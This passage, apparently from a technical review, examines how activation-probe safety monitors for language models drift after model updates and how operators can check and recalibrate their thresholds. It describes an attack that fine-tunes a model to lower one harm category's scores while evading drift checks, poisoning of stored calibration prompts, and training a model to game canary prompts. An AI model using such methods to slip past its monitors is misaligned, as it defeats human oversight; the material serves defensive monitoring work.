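| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | Under 10.2% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |

Counting and estimating differ by about two damaged cells and one undamaged cell, and Shire and Kim give no margins of error, so neither method is clearly better. Direct counting can be wrong because the stored prompts and the test prompts are different samples. When the true ratio is near 2, one sample can easily fall above the limit and the other below it.

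The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any difference between two sets of scores. Its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_s \left|F_0(s) - F_1(s)\right|,$$

where $F_0(s)$ and $F_1(s)$ are the shares of old and new scores at or below $s$. That gap is often in the middle of the distribution, far from the threshold. With 1,000 bell-shaped scores in each set, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations is enough for significance at the usual 5% level, though it raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. With 5,000 in each set, a shift of 0.07 is enough, and the rate rises only to about 1.2%. More prompts therefore make a count more accurate but make this test more likely to react to harmless changes.

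Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from the share of cases whose confidence exceeds a fitted cut-off. Shire and Kim adapted it to estimate the false-positive rate. Their version ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), but it flagged only about half as many damaged cells, so its limit for flagging was badly placed.

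The AUROC rule, built from Duan's criteria, raised no false alarms, but unlike the other checks, it needs labelled harmful prompts. An operator who has such prompts can use them better by measuring how many are detected at the threshold.

Results varied widely between updates, which the pooled figures do not show. In the update from Qwen2.5-7B base to instruct, the estimated-rate check flagged only about one of three damaged layers. In the Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 base update, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. Across nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, it flagged 96% of damaged cells and about 1% of undamaged ones. But when Shire and Kim removed test prompts that overlapped with one training dataset, the share of undamaged cells flagged in the six safety-trained versions rose from 1% to 22%, for reasons they could not explain.

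The overall rate can understate the rise among harmless prompts that only sound harmful, as in the Phi update. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct became Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 5.2 times as often as before, and harmless prompts overall 2.3 times as often. The operator can count harmless prompts that sound harmful separately, but each group then needs enough prompts.

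### What harmless prompts cannot reveal

The false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless prompts, and the true-positive rate only on the scores of harmful ones. If an update lowers only the scores of harmful prompts, the monitor misses more of them while every check on harmless prompts gives the same result. Often the scores of both groups shift together, as in the Mistral update that halved detection. The false-positive rate also fell sharply in that case, so a check that flagged unusually low rates would have caught the problem, but the operator couldn't have determined from the size of the fall how many harmful prompts the monitor now missed.

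The fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Berlin considers these two rates separately because a detector can have a perfectly calibrated false-positive rate and still catch almost no fraud. Before release, Berlin therefore compares candidate models' detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

A small labelled set of harmful prompts can reveal large drops in detection because detection rates are usually far from zero. With 100 prompts and a true detection rate of 74%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a fall to 37%, as in the Mistral update, would be obvious. Smaller drops require a paired comparison. If the new release misses 12 prompts that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed, detection has fallen by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.6. A fall of two or three points would be too small to distinguish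 from sampling error.

The labelled prompts should cover each kind of harm that matters. If one category makes up 5% of the set and its detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 points.

Shire and Kim tested this with an attack that fine-tuned a Mistral model to lower the scores of prompts from one harm category while keeping other prompts' scores the same. They made 30 attacked versions, covering three categories, two strengths and five random starting points. For one category, three of the five stronger versions cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without setting off either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

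Shire and Kim then tried a "canary" check, which used 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category and raised an alarm if detection fell too far in any category. It flagged all eight of the stronger versions in which the attack had cut detection by at least 10 points, both at the old threshold and at a reset one. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they designed the canary after scoring the attack and the attacker did not try to evade it. The canaries also gave only a rough estimate of the loss relative to the old release, coming within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the main test set in five of nine cases. They don't protect categories they don't cover, and an attacker who obtains the prompts could train the model to keep flagging them.

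### Setting the alarm's own limits

The chance of a false alarm depends on the sample size. Suppose an operator counts flags on fresh harmless prompts and raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or halved from 1%. If the true rate is still 1%, chance alone would trigger the alarm on 55% of checks with 200 prompts, 7% with 1,000 and under 0.1% with 5,000. With 1,000 prompts, most false alarms come from the lower limit, because a count of five or fewer is much more common than one of 20 or more. Reusing the stored prompts largely avoids this sampling noise.

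Changing the limits trades one kind of error for another. When Shire and Kim raised the estimated-rate check's lower limit from 0.5 to 0.67, it flagged six more of the 156 cells, all undamaged. They also tried limits of 0.2 and 5, and defined damage by the same cut-offs. Their averages imply that the check then flagged 82% of damaged cells and 6% of undamaged ones. An operator who can tolerate a temporary threefold rise in false alarms may prefer these wider limits, but would miss most of the failures in Shire and Kim's main results.

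Choosing an alarm's limits on the same cases used to test it makes the alarm look better than it is. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) provides an example from a related problem. It describes a scanner that looks for altered or missing safety training by measuring how far apart a model's activations are on harmful and harmless prompts, in units of the standard deviation within each group. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

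Messenger originally derived these limits from the same 14 models used to evaluate the scanner. For a fairer test, Messenger left out one model at a time, recalculated the limits from the other 13 and classified the omitted model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%), but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%. The passing limit ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

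Some of the errors may come from wrong labels. One model labelled safe complied with 95% of harmful requests, and the scanner rated it critical. Another, with its refusal behaviour partly removed, complied with 93% and was also rated critical instead of the expected warning. The other two errors were real misses, in which the scanner passed models that complied with 97% and 100% of the harmful requests.

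Messenger also reports that any passing limit between 3.5 and 4.5 classifies 100% of the original set correctly, and warns that this result reflects calibration on the test cases. That result is hard to reconcile with the two missed models, whose separations of 4.54 and 5.45 are above that range.

The prompts also add uncertainty. The scanner uses 16 prompt pairs for each of three safety concepts. When Messenger repeatedly resampled the pairs, the 95% interval for a model's separation was typically 3.4 units wide, and 26 of 42 intervals included the passing limit. One model's reported separation was 8.37, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The method picks the direction that best separates the available prompts and then measures separation on those same prompts, which biases the result upwards.

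The 71% figure comes from a different task, so it doesn't measure how well Shire and Kim's checks work. But their checks need the same kind of independent test. They chose the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing their first results. They also set the canary's limit so that none of 603 measurements on unattacked models would reach it, which guaranteed no false alarms on those measurements.

Messenger recommends setting limits using one group of models, writing the prompts independently and testing the limits on a larger, more varied group. For a drift alarm, an operator could set the limits using past updates and repeated runs of an unchanged release, then test them on later updates with different prompts. Few operators will have enough past updates to measure the miss rate precisely.

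## How should a threshold be recalibrated, and how often?

If an update moves a monitor's scores but keeps them in roughly the same order, an operator can choose a new threshold from the new release's scores on stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tested this on the nine results from the first phase of their experiments, where the worst frozen threshold flagged 15 times as many harmless prompts as intended. The new thresholds brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target. They did not always restore detection, and the method works only if the stored prompts resemble the traffic the monitor will score.

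### Re-setting the threshold

The old probe stays exactly as it is, so the procedure is short.

1. Take the harmless prompts that set the old threshold, and keep a second group of harmless prompts for checking.
2. Run the first group through the new release, using the template and settings it will have in deployment, and score the activations with the old probe.
3. Find the lowest score that at most 1% of these prompts reach. This is the new threshold.
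4. Run the second group through the new release and count how many prompts reach the new threshold.
5. Run labelled harmful prompts through the new release and measure how many the monitor catches.
6. Store the threshold with the release it belongs to, and switch to both at the same time.

The last step matters during a gradual rollout, when the old release still handles some requests and needs the old threshold.

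With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is usually the tenth-highest score. If the tenth and eleventh scores are equal, more than ten prompts would reach it, so the threshold moves up to the next higher score. Ties can make a target impossible to hit. Berlin's fraud detector gave its maximum score to 24 of 59,706 legitimate transactions, so its lowest possible nonzero false-positive rate was 0.04%. A judge model that gives whole-number ratings could have the same problem at much higher rates.

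Resetting the threshold takes one pass of the stored prompts through the new model and requires no new labels. The figures of 0.98 to 1.02 are averages over 200 random divisions of the prompts, and any single reset will be less exact. If an operator sets a threshold on 1,000 prompts and checks it on another 1,000 from the same source, a correct reset will flag between 3 and 20 of the second 1,000 about 95% of the time. The check in step 4 therefore detects only large mistakes unless the second group is much bigger.

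A threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores has a 46% chance of giving an actual false-alarm rate above 1%, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms needs a more cautious rule. Berlin cites a method by Tong, Feng and Li (2018) that limits this chance by using a higher score as the threshold. Keeping the chance below 5% means using the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores or the 39th-highest of 5,000. The higher threshold misses more harmful prompts, but a larger stored set reduces this loss because the threshold doesn't have to be raised as far.

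Resetting the threshold controls only the false-positive rate. The table gives the results for the update with the largest rise in false positives, from Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version.

| | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate, Aegis 2.0 | 1.0% | 15.1% | About 1% |
| True-positive rate, Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
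| True-positive rate, WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

The real loss in detection is the difference between the first and last columns, 4.5 points on Aegis and 8.7 on WildGuardMix. The drop between the last two columns is larger because the threshold before the re-set was far too low, which accounted for most of the detection that the re-set removed. The update had raised harmless scores slightly more than harmful ones, so raising the threshold in line with the harmless scores left more harmful prompts below it. In the other seven results, detection stayed close to its old level or rose above it.

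Shire and Kim also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. Its frozen threshold failed in seven of the nine cases, and resetting it brought the false-positive rate to within a factor of two of the target in all nine. Operators should store the prompts used to reset the threshold where nobody can tamper with them, because ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000 raised the new threshold so far that the monitor caught under 2% of harmful prompts.

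### Repairs that use traffic or rescale the activations

An operator who has no stored harmless prompts could try two methods that use ordinary traffic. In quantile transfer, the operator measures what share of past requests reached the old threshold, then sets the new threshold so that the same share reaches it on the new release. Restandardisation keeps the threshold and recalculates the mean and spread that the probe uses to rescale each activation. Shire and Kim tested both methods on the same nine results as the re-set.

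| Repair | Prompts used | False-positive rate relative to target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | About 1.6 to 15 |
| Re-set | 1,000 stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Re-set | 1,000 fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01 to 1.71 |
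| Restandardisation | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24.4 |

Quantile transfer works as long as the share of harmful requests stays the same. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the old threshold flags 1.7% of all traffic. If harmful requests rise to 5%, a threshold that still flags 1.7% can catch at most about a third of them, even if every request it flags is harmful. In the experiments, this rise cut detection to between 21% and 32%. When a quarter of the traffic was harmful, detection fell below 7%. Quantile transfer therefore works worst during an attack, when the share of harmful requests rises sharply.

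Restandardisation depends on the mix of prompts for a different reason. The probe's original mean came from a training set that was half harmful, so it lay midway between the harmful and harmless groups. If the operator recalculates it from traffic that is almost all harmless, the mean moves to the centre of the harmless group, and every score rises by about half the distance between the groups. If each group's scores are normally distributed and the group means are three standard deviations apart, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 20%. The measured errors were largest on WildGuardMix, where the probe separates the groups better. In eight of the nine cases, restandardising on traffic was worse than doing nothing.

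With the original half-and-half training prompts, restandardisation did much better, though re-setting the threshold was still more accurate. Restandardisation may be more useful when an operator wants to keep one threshold for several releases. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim cite, corrected only the mean after compressing a model. At its main layers, this recovered most of the detection that a fixed threshold had lost.

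### Why realignment repairs some monitors and not others

Neither a new threshold nor quantile transfer can help if an update has scrambled the order of the scores. Realignment tries to undo the change inside the model. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both releases and fits a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations back into the old ones,

$$\min_A \sum_i \left\lVert A\,h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

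The old probe then scores $A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$. A ridge map penalizes large entries in $A$, and a Procrustes map restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections. Fitting either map requires the old release's activations on the chosen prompts, so the operator must save them before retiring that release.

Duan tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* on 216 combinations of probe and update. In 105, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The best maps restored the personal-information monitor, which had lost the most, to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations for the same text.

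Shire and Kim seem to contradict this, because the false-positive rate was often still off target after they realigned their models. But the two studies started with different problems and defined success differently.

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem before the repair | Large loss of AUROC | AUROC nearly unchanged, threshold often off target |
| Definition of success | Recovers half of the lost AUROC, or raises it above 0.70 | False-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of the target |
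| Result | 111 of 111 | Ridge map: 0 of 27; Procrustes map: 14 of 27 |

A map can pass the first test and fail the second if it perfectly restores the order of the scores but shrinks their spread. In the bell-curve example with a 1% target, shrinking the spread by 15% would leave AUROC at 0.983 but lower the false-positive rate to 0.3% and detection from 75% to 60%. A ridge map might shrink the spread because it loses whatever part of the old activations it can't predict from the new ones. Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

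Realignment can also damage a working monitor. In the second phase of the experiments, the false-positive rate stayed close to its target after six of the nine updates. After ridge realignment, it was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 for all nine.

Duan's definition of success is fairly loose, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired if it recovered only to 0.71. The near-complete recovery of the personal-information and harmful-request monitors is more convincing than the count of 111. Realignment may work less well after larger updates. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim describe, applied realignment across the post-training stages of two models. This closed much of the gap to a newly trained probe, but in some cases the realigned probe did worse than the unrepaired one.

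The two results suggest checking AUROC on labelled prompts before choosing a repair. If AUROC has barely changed, the operator should re-set the threshold without realigning the activations. If it has dropped, realigning the activations or training a new probe can restore the ranking, and the operator should then set a threshold on the new scores.

### Probes that need less repair

Anchored probes are an attempt to make the ranking survive an update in the first place. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angle between its activations and those of every anchor,

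$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 angles as input instead of thousands of activations. A "local" anchored probe uses one layer, while a "global" one joins the activations of several layers before measuring the angles. The table shows the range of changes in AUROC, in percentage points, across four versions of fine-tuning on refusals.

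| Model | Standard probe | Local anchored probe | Global anchored probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −9.8 to −8.0 | −7.4 to −4.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.1 to −4.8 | −13.0 to −6.5 | −1.2 to −0.1 |

The global probe did best throughout and lost at most 0.3 points after quantization. The anchors may not explain all of its advantage, because it used six layers at once, while the standard probe's figures are averages over six probes that used one layer each. The local anchored probe, which also used one layer, did worse than the standard probe on the larger model. A fairer comparison would give the standard probe all six layers too.

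Operators should probably keep the anchors' original activations rather than recalculate them on the updated model. Recalculating would cancel out a change that moved the anchors and the prompts together, but for the global probe it made little difference in some cases and nearly doubled the loss in others.

The update tests measured only AUROC, so an anchored probe still needs a threshold check. When Bakker and Louizos moved anchored probes between different models, recall at a 10% false-positive rate usually fell by more than AUROC did. An operator also has to train an anchored probe on labelled prompts before the update, so anchoring can't fix a standard probe that has already failed.

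### Keeping the same scale across releases

Operators often use a monitor's score for several decisions. They might block a request at one threshold, alert a person at a lower one and log the request at a third. After each recalibration, every team that relies on the score has to change its settings. Berlin avoids this by converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale on which every value corresponds to a particular false-positive rate.

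The conversion uses only harmless cases. For each release, the software sorts their scores and estimates what share of new harmless cases would reach each one. It fills in the values between them with straight lines and translates the rates to the fixed scale. If 1% of harmless prompts reach a raw score of 1.2 on the old release and 1.9 on the new one, both scores become 0.30. Between rates of 1% and 0.1%, a raw score that a share $p$ of harmless cases reach becomes

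$$c = 0.30 + 0.20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{0.01}{p}\right),$$

so a rate of 0.3% corresponds to about 0.40. Software that blocks requests at 0.50 can keep that setting permanently, because 0.50 always means that about one harmless case in 1,000 reaches it.

Berlin fitted the conversion on 59,706 legitimate card transactions and tested it on 139,315 others.

| Value on the fixed scale | Intended false-positive rate | Measured rate |
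| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The agreement is close, although the last row depends on only 13 transactions. The scale continues to 0.95, which corresponds to one false alarm in a million, but with this much data the values above 0.70 are mostly extrapolation. An operator with 1,000 harmless prompts could not be very confident in even the 0.50 setting, because on average only one prompt would reach it.

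This test used one version of a fraud detector, not a language model or a series of releases. The method should also work for activation probes, since it amounts to resetting every threshold at once, but it has the same limits as a reset.

### Which harmless prompts to use

A threshold can badly miss its target false-positive rate on real traffic even if the model has not changed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that look in a model's internal signals for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and measured the rate on 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat.

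One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored harmless and malicious prompts. At the Dolly threshold, it flagged 23.6% of the ToxicChat prompts on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8%. Real users write in ways that the curated instructions don't represent, and the detectors gave many of their prompts higher scores. The small calibration set can't explain these results, because a threshold set on 200 prompts would rarely flag more than 9% of other prompts from the same source.

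Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead brought the false-positive rates closer to the target. It also showed that the detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack, including some on which their AUROC was high. The curated threshold had hidden this weakness by flagging too many prompts of every kind, as the frozen threshold did in the Mistral update.

*The Base Case*, the anonymous study of probes across post-training stages, found a similar limit after model updates. According to Shire and Kim, re-setting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the old threshold. Shire and Kim's own stored and fresh prompts came from the same datasets as their test prompts, so their figures of 0.96 to 1.02 describe the best case. If an operator's stored prompts are curated, re-setting the threshold can return the false-positive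 rate on those prompts to exactly 1% while the rate on real traffic stays several times higher.

Real requests are harder to use because someone has to remove the harmful ones. Suppose the threshold is set so that 1% of 1,000 supposedly harmless requests score above it. If five of those ten requests are actually harmful, the real false-positive rate is only about 0.5%, and the monitor misses more harmful requests than it should. People should therefore review at least the highest-scoring requests in the sample and judge each one by its content. Discarding requests just because the monitor flagged them would push the threshold too low.

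The operator can therefore keep the fixed reference set for detecting model changes and choose the threshold using a sample of recent, reviewed traffic, which reflects what users send now.

### When to recalibrate

Shire and Kim and *The Base Case* both recommend measuring the false-positive rate after every update and resetting the threshold if the rate has moved. Berlin refits the conversion for each release. Duan recommends always retesting a monitor after fine-tuning, but only spot checks after quantization. That advice is based on changes in AUROC, however, and quantization can shift scores without changing their order, which would leave AUROC the same but could change the false-positive rate. Checking the threshold takes little effort, so it is safer to do it after quantization too.

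Thresholds need checking even after a small update, since 25 steps of fine-tuning disturbed Shire and Kim's thresholds more than 400 did. Duan's program for predicting which probes will degrade can help when there aren't enough resources to retest every case. When 30% of cases could be retested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large AUROC drops than simpler ways of choosing which cases to retest. It doesn't predict threshold failures, so it can't replace counting flagged harmless prompts.

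Checking at known updates lets the operator recalibrate the threshold before any user reaches the new release, but it fails if nobody announces the change. An operator who runs downloaded weights controls most changes, though a software upgrade or an edited template can still go unnoticed. Customers of a hosted model are more exposed to unannounced changes, and their monitors, which usually score text, can also go out of date. A scheduled check catches these changes, but only after the monitor has been wrong for a while.

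None of these studies compares recalibration intervals, so there is no experimental basis for choosing a weekly or monthly schedule. The closest evidence is how often hosted models seem to change without notice. The suspected changes in the log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues average about one per endpoint every 20 months, and the changes in their border-input trial average about one every five months. Neither study tested whether the changes affected a monitor's threshold.

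An operator can still estimate how many extra errors a delay would cause. If checks are $D$ days apart and a change is equally likely at any time, the monitor runs with the wrong threshold for an average of $D/2$ days. The table assumes 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests a day. The middle column is for an update that raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%, and the last is for one that lowers the detection rate from 74% to 37%.

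| Days between checks | Extra false alarms before discovery | Extra harmful requests missed before discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 130 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 555 |

A check with 1,000 stored prompts adds only 1% to one day's requests, and a probe that reads only the prompt doesn't need the model to write a reply. Daily checks of such a probe are easy to justify even if most find nothing. A monitor that scores long reasoning traces takes more compute to check, so its operator might run the full set only when a lightweight detector finds a change.

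Scheduled checks on the fixed prompts can't reveal that users have started to send different requests. Berlin warns that a change in legitimate behaviour shifts the real false-positive rate at every threshold, whichever calibration method the operator uses. Operators therefore also need to replace the sample of recent traffic regularly, and more often when the traffic changes quickly. Detectors such as MTK need another check when their stored comparison prompts are replaced, because this changes the scores even if the model and the traffic stay the same.

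A team can check a threshold on a schedule without resetting it each time. Each new sample of 1,000 prompts gives a slightly different threshold, so frequent resets add random variation to a monitor that may have been working well. Automatic resets on unreviewed traffic are riskier. If harmful requests become more common over several months, each reset will raise the threshold a little, and the monitor will keep flagging about the same share of traffic while catching a shrinking share of the harmful requests.
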